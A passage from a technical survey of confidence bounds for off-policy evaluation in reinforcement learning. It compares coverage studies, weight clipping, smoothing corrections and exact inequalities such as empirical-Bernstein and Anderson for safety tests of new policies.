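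The exact bounds had error rates near zero in every plot, but a low error rate does not show that a bound is useful. Returns on the grid lie between 0 and 1, so any lower bound at or below zero is correct without any data, and three of the exact inequalities never produced a higher one. One plot of the bounds has an axis extending to −6 × 10⁵⁸, because these inequalities depend on the largest possible weight.

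Kostrikov and Nachum, testing importance sampling on Frozen Lake, found much worse coverage than Thomas did. The difference may come partly from the policies and partly from what counted as an error. Kostrikov and Nachum scored two-sided intervals, so an upper end below the true value was an error. Thomas scored lower bounds, so an estimate that was far too low gave a loose bound, which counted as correct.

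### When the new policy is worse

Thomas's combination of BCa and self-normalised per-decision weights gave the tightest bounds in all three tasks, and he recommends it when an approximate bound is acceptable. In the three grid comparisons where the new policy was better than the old one, the combination's error rate was again about 5%.

In two other grid comparisons the new policy was worse, and the error rate was far too high with few trajectories, mainly because the estimator is biased towards the old policy's return. In the harder case, the old policy's expected return was about 0.97, and the bounds were near that value although the new policy's return was lower. Even the average of the 100 bounds was above the true value. Thomas plotted the error rates on an axis that runs to 100% for this case and 30% for the other, whereas 10% or 15% was enough for the comparisons with a better new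 policy. The error rates therefore probably peaked above 50% in the harder case and above 20% in the other. With more trajectories, they fell to those of the other approximate bounds.

This failure is large enough to be clear despite the small number of trials. A researcher who had tested only Mountain Car and the advertising simulator would have missed it and concluded that self-normalisation was safe, because the new policies on both tasks were better than the old ones.

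Undercoverage also affects comparisons of tightness. Thomas averaged all the bounds from his 100 trials, including the wrong ones. A wrong lower bound is one above the true value, so including it raises the average. Hanna and colleagues noticed that this can make a method look tighter just because it errs more often, so they averaged only the valid bounds. But a method that is often wrong can still look tight this way, because the average includes only the few bounds that happen to fall just below the true value. Readers therefore need the error rate to interpret either average.

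### The severe error rate

In the two comparisons where the new policy was worse, the severe error rate (the share of lower bounds that exceed the expected returns of both policies) stayed at a level Thomas considers reasonable, even where the ordinary error rate was far too high. For this reason, he calls the high error rates concerning but "not damning".

This is the right rate to measure for an improvement test, because the threshold is the old policy's expected return and only a severe error can let a worse policy pass.

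The defence depends on that threshold. Suppose the old policy's return is 0.97, and a tester sets the threshold at 0.95 because they will accept a small loss in exchange for a cheaper policy. Any policy whose lower bound falls between 0.95 and 0.97 then passes, whatever its true return, and none of these passes are counted as errors in the severe error rate. Self-normalised bounds tend to fall roughly in this range when there are few trajectories.

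Thomas notes that when a log mixes data from several old policies, the bound may be valid only for the best of them. If that policy is not the one now in use, a threshold based on the current policy can be too low to stop a bad replacement.

A low severe error rate on the grid does not guarantee a low rate on other tasks either. The rate is low only if the self-normalised estimate stays near or below the better of the two expected returns. In the earlier example with a rare disaster, the estimate was typically about 0.93, while the expected returns were 0.505 and 0.325, so almost every data set would give a severe error.

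The measure therefore supports using BCa with self-normalised weights for improvement tests on tasks like the grid, but it does not justify attaching 95% confidence to the bound itself. To show a company how its new advertising policy was likely to perform, Thomas plotted lower bounds from an exact inequality without self-normalised weights.

### Very small samples

Hanna and colleagues used more trials, 400 at each sample size on Mountain Car and 100 on CliffWorld. They tested two methods of their own. One bootstraps a learned model of the environment. The other, weighted doubly robust bootstrapping, reduces the variance of the estimate by using self-normalised weights and a learned model. They computed 95% lower bounds from 2,000 resamples and compared them with BCa bounds from importance sampling.

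They report that all methods had error rates close to the permitted 5% in both tasks, but warn that the rates can exceed 5% with only two trajectories. Two trajectories allow three different resamples: the first trajectory twice, the second twice, or one of each. Each has a probability of at least a quarter, so the 5% quantile is the smallest of the three estimates. When the estimate is an average of weighted returns, this quantile is the smaller of the two returns, and the bound is wrong whenever both exceed ρ(π). This happens in 25% of data sets if half of all weighted returns are above ρ(π), and in 4% if only a fifth are, as can happen when the distribution has a long upper tail.

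On Mountain Car, the error rates of the two new methods were well below 5%, yet their bounds were no looser than the others. This is partly because the estimates vary little. The learned model's pessimistic default for missing actions also kept the estimates low. An error rate can therefore be low because the estimate is too low rather than because the interval is wide enough, and a model with an optimistic bias would have produced a high error rate.

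In CliffWorld, Hanna and colleagues produced such a bias by deliberately giving one version of the model a form that could not represent the true environment. As data accumulated, that version's lower bound settled at too low a value, so it was safe but loose. The interval around a biased estimate keeps shrinking, so its lower bound ends up either almost always right or almost always wrong, depending on the direction of the bias. Hanna and colleagues point out that the bias here happened to be in the safe direction.

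Hanna and colleagues also tested policies that favoured self-normalised weights, which bias estimates towards the old policy's performance. On Mountain Car, the old policy chose actions at random and was much worse than the new one, so this bias made the lower bounds conservative. On CliffWorld, the old policy was a noisier version of the new one and probably worse. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the bias makes lower bounds too high when the old policy is better, but they did not measure by how much.

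Intervals can undercover in small samples even when the method uses no importance weights. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, studied a method that works backwards from the last step, using regression rather than products of action ratios to estimate the return that follows each state and action under the new policy. They tested two-sided 90% bootstrap intervals on Cliff Walking, a grid task to which they added random moves. With ten episodes the intervals undercovered, and coverage approached 90% as the number of episodes grew. Hao and colleagues recommend the bootstrap only with more than about 50 episodes.

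With enough episodes, the intervals from the regression-based estimator were almost as narrow as an ideal interval computed from the true distribution of the errors. They were also much narrower than intervals from the concentration inequality of Thomas and colleagues, even when the old and new policies were identical. An estimator that avoids long products of ratios can therefore give narrow intervals with good coverage at moderate sample sizes. However, this estimator relies on a different assumption, that the regression can represent the expected returns at every step. If it cannot, the estimate may be biased in the same way as an estimate from a wrong model of the environment.

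Hao and colleagues also show that the bootstrap distribution has the wrong shape if the program resamples individual steps as if they were independent, because steps within an episode depend on each other. In their demonstration, resampling whole episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of the errors, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one. They criticise Kostrikov and Nachum for resampling steps. A bootstrap of weighted returns avoids this mistake because each value represents a whole trajectory.

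### Counting bad policies instead of wrong bounds

Thomas and colleagues' policy-improvement paper reports the most reassuring results in this literature, from a different kind of experiment. They ran the whole incremental algorithm, including the search for candidates, and counted how often it declared a bad policy safe. With δ = 0.05, they found error rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car and no errors on the grid or in the advertising task, whether they used the concentration inequality, Student's t or BCa.

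These rates do not show that the bounds have 95% coverage, because a bad pass occurs only if the search proposes a policy below the threshold and the bound for that policy still reaches the threshold. Suppose 5% of candidates are bad and the bound is wrong in 12% of data sets for every candidate. The rate of bad passes is then at most 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.6%, even though the bound's error rate is more than twice the nominal 5%.

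Most wrong bounds in such an experiment do no visible harm. If the threshold is 0.3 and a candidate has an expected return of 0.6, a lower bound of 0.7 is wrong, but passing the policy is the right decision. The accuracy of the bound matters less as candidates rise further above the threshold. Thomas and colleagues kept the threshold at the initial policy's estimated return throughout each run, while the policies improved quickly. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the versions using Student's t and BCa already produced policies with average returns between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

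The search also screens out bad candidates, so a clearly bad policy seldom reaches the test. With a weaker search, or a task where few improvements exist, more of the candidates would be bad, and more bad policies would pass the test with the same bound.

Thomas and colleagues did 100 runs on Mountain Car, so the smallest nonzero error rate per run would be 1%. The 0.6% is therefore probably a rate over something more numerous, such as individual safety tests. Each run added 50 trajectories per round up to 900, which makes 18 rounds per run and 1,800 tests in total. If they counted tests, a rate just below 0.6% would mean ten bad passes, which could have occurred in as many as ten of the 100 runs. The advertising experiment had only ten runs, and zero errors in ten is compatible with an actual rate of up to 26% per run.

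Still, the experiment measures the rate of bad passes, which a coverage study leaves out. The low rate is evidence that the incremental version's reuse of old test data did little harm on these three tasks. Researchers could measure both kinds of error in the same runs just by comparing each bound with the candidate's true return, including for candidates that fail.

### Heavy tails in a 2026 simulation

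Yao and Tikhonov varied the heaviness of the tail in a controlled way, which none of these experiments did. They used a statistical simulation without reinforcement learning, drawing 10,000 points from a 32-dimensional normal distribution and reweighting them to represent a wider one. The weights have the same distribution as those of 32-step trajectories in which each action is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution that does not depend on the state. They estimated one coordinate's average, whose true value is 0.

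In the easier case, the target distribution had 1.33 times the variance of the sampling distribution, which gives a Pareto k of 0.25, or a tail index α of 4. Intervals from self-normalised importance sampling had coverage close to the nominal level. So did intervals from Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted Pareto distribution.

In the harder case the target had four times the variance, which gives a k of 0.75 and an α of 1.33, so the weights had infinite variance. Both kinds of interval were now "severely overconfident". Self-normalised intervals can fail here because the usual standard error formula adds up the squared weights, each multiplied by the squared distance between its draw and the estimate. If one weight dominates, the estimate almost equals that draw, so the largest weight adds almost nothing to the standard error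 and the interval becomes too narrow.

By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the required number of draws is exp(D), which is about 2 in the easier case and about 160 billion in the harder one, so 10,000 draws are far more than enough for the first and far too few for the second. The simulation confirms that intervals can be badly wrong in heavy tails even with a large sample, but it doesn't show where coverage starts to fail. The easier case is also much milder than the 20-step example, with an average squared weight of about 6.6 compared with about 19,800.

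Intervals from Yao and Tikhonov's method, post-stratified importance sampling, had coverage close to the nominal level in both cases. The method fits one model to the distribution of the weights, including the tail beyond the largest observed weight, and another to the average outcome at each weight. It then combines the two models and accounts for the uncertainty in both when computing the interval.

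The test favoured this method because the weights depended only on a point's distance from the centre, so by symmetry the average of the coordinate was 0 at every weight. Draws missing from the tail would have had the same average as those in the sample, so a model that extrapolated from small weights to large ones was unlikely to err. In a safety test, the trajectories with large weights may be the ones with unusual returns or harms. Yao and Tikhonov caution that their intervals have no guaranteed coverage in repeated samples. Their method also assumes smooth distributions, so it doesn't directly apply to a choice between a few discrete actions.

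### The measured rates side by side

The rows for Thomas and for Hanna and colleagues concern lower bounds on returns. Those for Hao and colleagues and for Yao and Tikhonov concern two-sided intervals. The two rows on whole algorithms count bad policies that passed. No row gives the error rate of an upper bound on a reweighted cost, where missing weights cause the most harm.

| Study and task | Weights | Sample size | Trials | Nominal error | Measured error |
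|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, grid, t and BCa | Per-decision | About 10 to 10,000 | 100 | 5% | About 5%, sometimes higher |
| Thomas, grid, exact bounds | Ordinary or per-decision | About 10 to 10,000 | 100 | At most 5% | Near 0 |
| Thomas, grid, BCa, better new policy | Self-normalised | About 10 to 10,000 | 100 | 5% | About 5% |
| Thomas, grid, BCa, worse new policy | Self-normalised | Small samples | 100 | 5% | Far above 5% |
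| Hanna and colleagues, Mountain Car, new methods | None, or self-normalised with a model | From 2 | 400 | 5% | Well below 5%, but can exceed it at 2 |
| Hanna and colleagues, CliffWorld | None, or self-normalised with a model | From 2 | 100 | 5% | About 5%, but can exceed it at 2 |
| Hao and colleagues, Cliff Walking | None | 10 | – | 10% | Above 10% |
| Thomas and colleagues, whole algorithm, Mountain Car | Ordinary | Up to 900 | 100 | 5% | Below 0.6% |
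| Thomas and colleagues, whole algorithm, grid and advertising | Ordinary | Up to 1,400 and 3,000 | 100 and 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Yao and Tikhonov, k = 0.25 | Self-normalised or Pareto-smoothed | 10,000 | – | Several levels | Close to nominal |
| Yao and Tikhonov, k = 0.75 | Self-normalised or Pareto-smoothed | 10,000 | – | Several levels | Far above nominal |

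## Weight clipping and the bias it introduces

Bounds on reweighted data usually fail because a few trajectories have enormous weights and the sample misses them. Clipping limits how much any one trajectory can add to the average. This makes the average stable at ordinary sample sizes, but it changes what the average estimates.

### Three ways to clip

Suppose a trajectory has a weight of 175 and a return of 0.1, so its weighted return is 17.5. If the tester sets a threshold of 20, capping the weight reduces the weighted return to 2, while capping the weighted return changes nothing because 17.5 is already below the threshold. Some testers instead set every weight above the threshold to zero, which makes this trajectory's weighted return zero. Thomas calls capping "collapsing" and uses "clipping" only for setting weights to zero.

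If returns lie between 0 and 1, capping the weighted return removes the least at any given threshold. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to prefer it. In problems with one decision per record, capping the weighted reward is the correction that gives the highest lower bound on reward, for a bound that uses the average and the average square. Capping the weight does equally well if every reward is 0 or 1, but not in general.

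### The lost mean

Let X be a weighted return and c the cap. Capping lowers the mean by the average amount by which X exceeds c:

E[X] − E[min(X, c)] = E[(X − c)⁺]

where (X − c)⁺ is X − c if X is above c and 0 otherwise. In the 20-step example with a return of 1 for every trajectory, two caps have these effects:

| Cap | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 141 | 730 |
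| 2,000 | 0.65 | 24 | 65 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 12 |

Capping the weights at 20 makes the standard deviation about 90 times smaller, but it also lowers the mean by 84%. Collecting more trajectories doesn't reduce this bias.

With a heavy tail, the part of the mean lost to clipping shrinks slowly as the cap c rises. If P(X > x) = x^(−α) for large x, the loss is c^(1−α)/(α − 1). At a tail index of α = 1.4, which matches the convergence rate in the Criteo log, halving the loss requires a cap 5.7 times as high, and the higher cap makes the variance 2.8 times as large.

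### Safe for rewards, unsafe for harm

Since min(X, c) never exceeds X, the capped mean never exceeds ρ(π). A lower bound on the capped mean with coverage of 1 − δ is therefore also a lower bound on ρ(π) with at least that coverage, though the mean lost to capping makes it looser.

The argument holds for the other two variants only if returns are never negative. If a return is −1, lowering its weight from 500 to 20 raises the weighted return from −500 to −20, so the clipped mean can exceed the true mean. Capping the weighted return at a positive c is still safe with negative returns, but it does not limit large negative values.

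When a test uses an upper bound on cost, clipping can let a harmful policy pass. A cap of 20 reduces the weight of the rare harmful action from 500 to 20. Since β takes that action with probability 0.001, the capped mean is only 0.02, while the true expected cost is 0.5. With a million trials, the upper t bound is about 0.021, so a test with a cost limit of 0.05 passes the policy almost every time. Those trials would contain about 1,000 harmful actions, enough to estimate the true cost well without the cap.

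### What an upper bound has to add back

Bottou and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), found a way to limit the hidden cost. Nobody knows the costs in the clipped part, but the full weights average 1, so the average clipped weight W̄ shows how much weight is missing. If no cost exceeds M, the missing weight can add at most M(1 − W̄). With Ȳ for the mean of the clipped weighted costs, the true expected cost Y satisfies

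Ȳ ≤ Y ≤ Ȳ + M(1 − W̄)

The derivation covers weights set to zero and, in an appendix, capped weights. In the rare harmful action example, the capped weights average 0.52, so 0.48 of the weight is missing and the upper limit is 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.5. This equals the true cost because all the missing weight belongs to an action with the maximum cost.

Ma and colleagues prove the same limit for any replacement weight that never exceeds the original. The formula, Ȳ + M(1 − W̄), is a clipped version of rescoring because it equals M minus the clipped mean of w(M − C), where C is the cost. M − C is never negative, so the one-sided argument for rewards applies to it. Like rescoring, the limit remains valid when β has zero probability of taking some of π's actions, but it can make a harmless policy look dangerous.

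If every trajectory in the 20-step example has a cost of 0, the upper limit is 0.84 with a cap of 20 and 0.35 with a cap of 2,000, however much data the tester collects.

Ȳ and W̄ are unknown means, so the tester needs confidence bounds on both. Bottou and colleagues report two separate intervals: an "outer" interval for the uncertainty about Ȳ, which more data of the same kind will reduce, and an "inner" interval for the possible contribution of the missing weight. If the inner interval is wide, they advise making the old policy explore more when it collects data. An upper bound that combines the bounds on Ȳ and W̄ can fail if either one fails, so its error rate can reach 2δ unless the tester divides δ between them. Directly bounding the mean of the clipped w(M − C) avoids this problem.

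They studied advertisement placement on the Bing search engine. They randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position, collected 22 million result pages over five weeks, and estimated the effect of lowering the minimum scores by about 18%. Results from a second group of pages that used the lower minimums closely matched the estimates. This was an easy case, because the change corresponds to an average squared weight of only about 1.5, a tiny fraction of the value in the 20-step example.

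Bottou and colleagues also narrowed the inner interval in two ways. Some pages had no eligible advertisements and would have received no clicks under any scores, so they needed no reweighting. For the other pages, the researchers computed the weights from the probability of the displayed set of advertisements instead of the probability of the exact scores. Many different scores lead to the same display, so the ratios were less extreme and clipping removed less weight.

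### Thresholds chosen from the data

Bottou and colleagues set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data and report very consistent results in practice. They concede in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data. Thomas therefore classifies their interval as approximate, even when they compute it with an exact inequality.

The inequality assumes independent values within a fixed range. If a tester sets the threshold using the same data, all the clipped values depend on the same large weight, and their range changes from one data set to the next. If the tester also computes lower bounds at 20 thresholds and keeps the highest, the error rate can reach 20δ, as it can when a search tests 20 policies on the same data. The actual increase is probably much smaller because the 20 bounds are closely related, but the proof no longer guarantees an error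 rate of at most δ.

The fifth-largest weight can also be a poor threshold. In the 20-step example with 100 trajectories, it is usually 0.24. The rule removes all weights of that size or larger, and the rest contribute about 0.002 to a true mean of 1. In the example of the rare harmful action, fewer than five harmful actions usually occur in 500 trials. The fifth-largest weight is then the ordinary weight of 0.5005, so the rule sets every weight to zero. In both cases the intervals remain wide enough but are useless.

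The remedy is to use one part of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the trajectories, use them to predict the lower bound each cap would give on the others, and choose the cap with the highest predicted bound. Thomas's dissertation uses one fifth, on the grounds that this can waste at most 20% of the data.

On the 100,000 Mountain Car trajectories, the best cap was around 100, about a third of the largest weighted return observed. In a simulation with gamma-distributed data, Thomas found that the best cap depends on the sample size, and that too high a cap is especially harmful with few samples. On the grid, his method gave tighter lower bounds than the fifth-largest rule in every comparison. He thinks this is because his method chooses a better cap, though capping large values instead of discarding them may also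 have helped.

A tester can avoid splitting the data by choosing a cap that depends only on the number of trajectories, such as √n. This keeps the bound exact if the underlying inequality is exact, but the cap may be far from the best one.

### A nearly normal average around the wrong mean

Clipping brings the distribution of the average closer to normal, as Student's t interval requires. In the 20-step example with 10,000 trajectories and a cap of 20, the average has a skewness of 0.12. The t interval then works well for the capped mean of 0.16, but its upper bound is about 0.18, which is below the true mean of 1 in practically every data set. Without a cap, the upper bound is too low in 47% of data sets, and a cap of 2,000 raises this to about 49%.

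When the variance is infinite, no choice of cap solves the problem. Suppose P(X > x) = x^(−1.5). For a high cap c, the lost mean is 2/√c, and the standard error of the capped average is about 2c^(1/4)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

lost mean / standard error ≈ √(n × c^(−1.5))

The quantity under the square root is the expected number of trajectories above the cap. If that number is 25, the interval is centred five standard errors too low. If it is one, the interval is centred one standard error too low, and a 95% upper bound falls below the true value about 26% of the time, even if the average is exactly normal. Raising the cap further reduces the bias but brings back the skewness. With 10,000 trajectories and a cap of √n, about ten trajectories exceed the cap, and the bias is more than three standard errors.

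The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling capped values gives results that vary around the capped average. BCa's corrections cannot restore the part of the mean lost to capping. The tester can instead bootstrap w(M − C) with capped weights, which counts the missing weight at the maximum cost.

Clipping makes approximate methods safer for lower bounds on returns that are never negative. In the earlier example with a rare beneficial action and 900 trials, the BCa lower bound was wrong in 6.3% of data sets. With a cap of 100, each occurrence of the action adds only 0.11 to the estimate. Even the estimate then exceeds the true value of 0.5 only when there are five or more occurrences, which happens in 0.2% of data sets. However, the cap also lowers the mean of the estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, so the test will rarely pass the policy if the threshold is much above 0.1.

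### Smooth corrections

A cap reduces weights of 21 and 100,000 to the same value. Several other methods shrink large weights gradually. The table applies them to the weight of 500 from the rare-action examples, where π takes the action with probability 0.5 and β with probability 0.001. The last column shows on which side, upper or lower, researchers have proved a finite-sample bound for nonnegative rewards.

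| Correction | New weight | 500 becomes | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 | min(w, 20) | 20 | Lower |
| Exponential smoothing | π / β^0.5 | 16 | Lower |
| Implicit exploration | π / (β + 0.01) | 45 | Lower |
| Logarithmic smoothing | ln(1 + 0.05w) / 0.05 | 65 | Lower |
| Power mean, exponent −1 | w / (0.95 + 0.05w) | 19 | Both, given the average squared weight |
| Pareto smoothing | Value from a fitted tail | Depends on the data | Neither |

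The first four corrections never increase a weight, so the one-sided argument applies to them. Sakhi and colleagues prove lower bounds on reward for all corrections of this kind. Pareto smoothing can raise or lower a weight, so its construction doesn't guarantee that either side of the interval is safe. Its intervals were badly overconfident in Yao and Tikhonov's heavy-tailed simulation.

Metelli and colleagues proposed the power-mean correction in 2021. It averages each weight with 1, using a type of average that limits large values. Weights below 1 rise slightly, so the corrected mean is not necessarily below the true one. The guarantee limits the error in both directions, but it requires the average squared weight to be finite. The tester must also know that average or have a reliable upper limit on it, which a sample without the large weights cannot provide.

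Logarithmic smoothing needs no such information. It replaces a weighted return X with ln(1 + λX)/λ, where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. Small values hardly change, and large ones grow only logarithmically. The lower bound that Sakhi and colleagues derive is equivalent to

L = [(δ × ∏ᵢ(1 + λXᵢ))^(1/n) − 1] / λ

Because the records are independent, the product has expected value (1 + λρ(π))ⁿ. L can exceed ρ(π) only if the product exceeds 1/δ times this value. The product is nonnegative, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most δ. The bound is therefore exact at every sample size, even when the weights have infinite variance.

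Sakhi and colleagues leave sequential problems to future work because their bounds assume independent records. But the proof above needs only independent, nonnegative values with the same mean, so it also covers the weighted returns of whole trajectories. In the 20-step example with 10,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1/√n, L is typically about 0.27, which is a valid bound but far below the true value of 1.

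In the other direction, their limit on the error contains an unknown average that depends on the squared weights, so the tester can't compute an upper bound from it. Rescoring avoids this problem. When the harmful action is missing from 500 trials, every rescored return has a weighted value of 0.5005. With λ = 1/√500, the lower bound on the return is about 0.36, so the upper bound on the cost is about 0.64. This is above the true cost of 0.5, whereas the t bound for the same data is below it, at 0.4995.

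Sakhi and colleagues compared the tightness of several lower bounds on a classification task recast as a choice between actions. With 256 records, the bound from logarithmic smoothing was 36% below the true reward, while an earlier bound for clipped weights was 92% below it. With 16,384 records, the gaps were 3.5% and 14%. The old policy gave every action a reasonable probability, so the weights were much less extreme than those in the 20-step example.

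They then used their bounds to choose between four policies in 110 scenarios. The bounds never led to a policy worse than the current one, whereas choosing by the estimated reward alone sometimes did.

These lower bounds apply to one policy chosen without the test data. Sakhi and colleagues prove a second bound for policies found by searching the same data. It holds for all candidate policies at once, with a penalty that grows as a policy moves away from a reference policy fixed in advance. The power-mean correction has no comparable guarantee, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes its use in policy search as a heuristic without a theoretical basis. In that work's experiments, a correction with a proved bound led to better policies, especially when the old policy was poor.

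*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) addresses two weaknesses of the 2024 bound for policy search. That bound covers a single batch of data, so a tester cannot use it to retrain on all past data when a new batch arrives. It also contains a variance-like term that stays above zero even when the old policy is the best one. The 2025 paper changes the objective and the estimator so that learning can continue over successive batches and converge faster.

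## Empirical-Bernstein and other exact bounds

The best-known exact bounds come from inequalities for values in a known range, and the range of a weighted return can be enormous. Much of the work on exact safety tests has tried to remove the range from the bound. The logarithmic-smoothing bound is exact and needs no limit on the weights.

### Three inequalities and the range

Suppose n independent weighted returns lie between 0 and b, with average X̄ and sample standard deviation s. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

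L = X̄ − b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

It uses nothing about the data except the average, so it has to allow for the largest variance that the range permits. Maurer and Pontil's empirical-Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance:

L = X̄ − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The logarithm contains 2/δ because the proof splits δ equally between error in the average and the chance that s is too small. At δ = 0.05, the range term is 1.22b/√n in Hoeffding's bound and about 8.6b/n in the empirical-Bernstein bound. The second term is smaller once n exceeds about 50. Thomas observed this crossover on Mountain Car, where Hoeffding's bound was tighter at first but looser as trajectories accumulated.

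Anderson's inequality does not contain b at all. With the values sorted from z₁ to zₙ and z₀ = 0, the version that Thomas and colleagues use is

L = zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min(1, i/n + ε), summed from i = 0 to n − 1

where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). In effect, the formula sets the largest values in the sample to zero, up to a share ε of the sample, and averages the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample above any level exceeds the true share by at most ε, so removing that much from the top is enough to correct for luck.

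The range b of a weighted return grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Unless the tester knows more about the task, they have to set b by assuming the largest action ratio at every step. In the 20-step example, b is 127,482. With 10,000 trajectories, this range lowers Hoeffding's bound by about 1,560 and the empirical-Bernstein bound by about 110, even though the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

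### Capping the empirical-Bernstein bound

Thomas and colleagues replace b with a cap c. If Y = min(X, c), with average Ȳ and sample standard deviation s_Y, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − s_Y × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide each capped value by c, so that Z = Y/c lies between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Maurer and Pontil's theorem, which is an upper bound, to 1 − Z.
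3. Rearrange the result into a lower bound on the mean of Z, and multiply by c to get a lower bound on the mean of Y.
4. Since capping never raises a value, the mean of Y is at most ρ(π), so the bound also holds for ρ(π).

The theorem requires the weighted returns to be nonnegative and independent, but not identically distributed. The cap must be fixed without looking at the data used to compute the bound. The full version gives each trajectory its own cap, so a tester can combine data from several old policies. Anderson's inequality requires a single old policy because it compares the whole sample with one distribution.

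A tester can also fix the threshold and solve for the confidence. Setting the right-hand side equal to ρ₀ gives a quadratic equation in √ln(2/δ), and solving it gives the smallest δ at which the policy would still pass. Passing every policy whose confidence is at least 95% is the same rule as before.

### The comparison on Mountain Car

The simplified Mountain Car task had 20 steps. The largest ratio for any single action was about 3, which allows a weighted return of up to about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. Among 100,000 trajectories, the largest weighted return was around 316 and the average was 0.191. From these data, Thomas and colleagues computed four 95% lower bounds:

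| Inequality | Lower bound on the expected return |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical-Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are valid but uninformative, because the expected return is between 0 and 1 and so is known to exceed them without any data. They correspond to a range of about 1.5 billion, which is slightly less than the stated maximum, but the difference has no practical effect. The empirical-Bernstein bound would need about 130 billion trajectories for its range term to fall to 0.1, and Hoeffding's would need about 3 × 10²⁰.

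With 100,000 trajectories, ε is 0.43%, so Anderson's bound sets about 430 of the largest weighted returns to zero. This lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so 0.43% of the trajectories supplied about 71% of the estimate.

With a cap of around 100, the range term in the capped bound is 0.009. The rest of the gap between 0.154 and 0.191 comes from the variance term and the part of the average that capping removes. The comparison covers one data set and measures tightness, since all four bounds are proved to have an error rate of at most 5%.

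### The rare harmful action again

In the example where π takes a harmful action half the time and β takes it once in 1,000 trials, the harmful action is missing from 61% of data sets with 500 trials. For those data sets, Student's t gives an upper bound on cost below the true value of 0.5, with or without rescoring. The table below shows the exact bounds for the same data. The second column uses the known range of 500, and in the last column Hoeffding's bound and the empirical-Bernstein bound use a cap fixed at 1.

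| Method | Upper bound from weighted costs | Upper bound from rescored data |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0 | 0.4995 |
| Hoeffding | 27 | 0.554 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | 8.6 | 0.517 |
| Anderson | 30 | 0.530 |

The exact bounds from weighted costs are valid but uninformative, because they exceed 1, the highest cost any policy can have. No exact method could do much better from these values alone. After 500 zeros, a weighted cost of 500 could still have a probability of 0.6%, since an event with that probability is absent from 5% of data sets of 500 samples. That possibility would add 3 to the expected cost.

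Rescoring gives a useful bound because it assigns the maximum cost to behaviour missing from the data. If the harmful action never appears, every weighted return is 0.5005. The empirical-Bernstein bound subtracts 0.017 to allow for chance, which gives a lower bound of 0.483 on the return and an upper bound of 0.517 on the cost. If the harmful action appears, the bound on the cost only rises. With 500 trials, the empirical-Bernstein bound is therefore never wrong in this example, whereas the rescored t bound is wrong 61% of the time.

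The cap is essential here. A tester who has never seen the harmful action cannot rule out that it earns a return of 1, so without the cap the range of the rescored data would still be 500, and the empirical-Bernstein lower bound on the return would be −8.1.

### What no method can do

Every upper bound in that table uses some knowledge beyond the sample, such as a range for the weighted costs or the fact that costs lie between 0 and 1. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that some such knowledge is necessary. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) restates their result that any rule for turning n observations into a finite interval for the mean has coverage arbitrarily close to zero for some distributions with finite variance.

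Hammouda and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related result on testing, using two distributions. Both equal −A with probability 1 − τ. With probability τ, the first equals A/τ − A, so its mean is 0. With the same probability, the second is 1/√τ above or below −A, each equally likely, so its mean is −A. If τ is tiny, all n samples from either distribution almost certainly equal −A. An interval computed from those samples must contain both 0 and −A to cover the mean in both cases. Since A can be any size, no finite interval is wide enough for every such pair of distributions.

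The central limit theorem still holds for each distribution separately. For any fixed τ, the rare value will eventually appear as the sample grows. But no single sample size is enough for every τ, and the tester cannot determine τ from a sample of identical values.

This result does not apply to lower bounds on the mean of nonnegative values, because missing a rare large value makes the estimated mean too low. Zero is always a valid lower bound, and the capped and Anderson bounds improve on it without requiring a known maximum. An upper bound can still fail, because a value missing from the sample could raise the true mean by any amount.

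A safety test can still have an upper bound, and even a two-sided interval, when the weights have no maximum, because the tester knows that returns are at most 1 and that the weights average 1. Rescoring uses both facts to turn a lower bound on the mean of w(1 − R) into an upper bound on ρ(π). Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call rescoring the "mirroring trick" and credit Thomas and colleagues with first using it on reweighted data. Rescoring does not contradict Bahadur and Savage's result, which concerns a tester who has only a list of numbers.

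### Median-of-means and effective sample size

Median-of-means is a popular estimator for heavy-tailed data. The tester splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so one enormous value can distort only one group's average. If the variance σ² is finite, the estimate is within a constant times σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, which is almost as good as the error bound for the sample mean of normal data.

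This limit on the error contains σ, so a tester can use it to compute an interval only if they know σ or have a reliable upper limit on it. The sample standard deviation cannot replace σ, because it is too small when the large weights are missing from the sample. Thomas uses an exact upper bound on the variance, but that bound depends on the range, so the final result again has a term proportional to b/√n.

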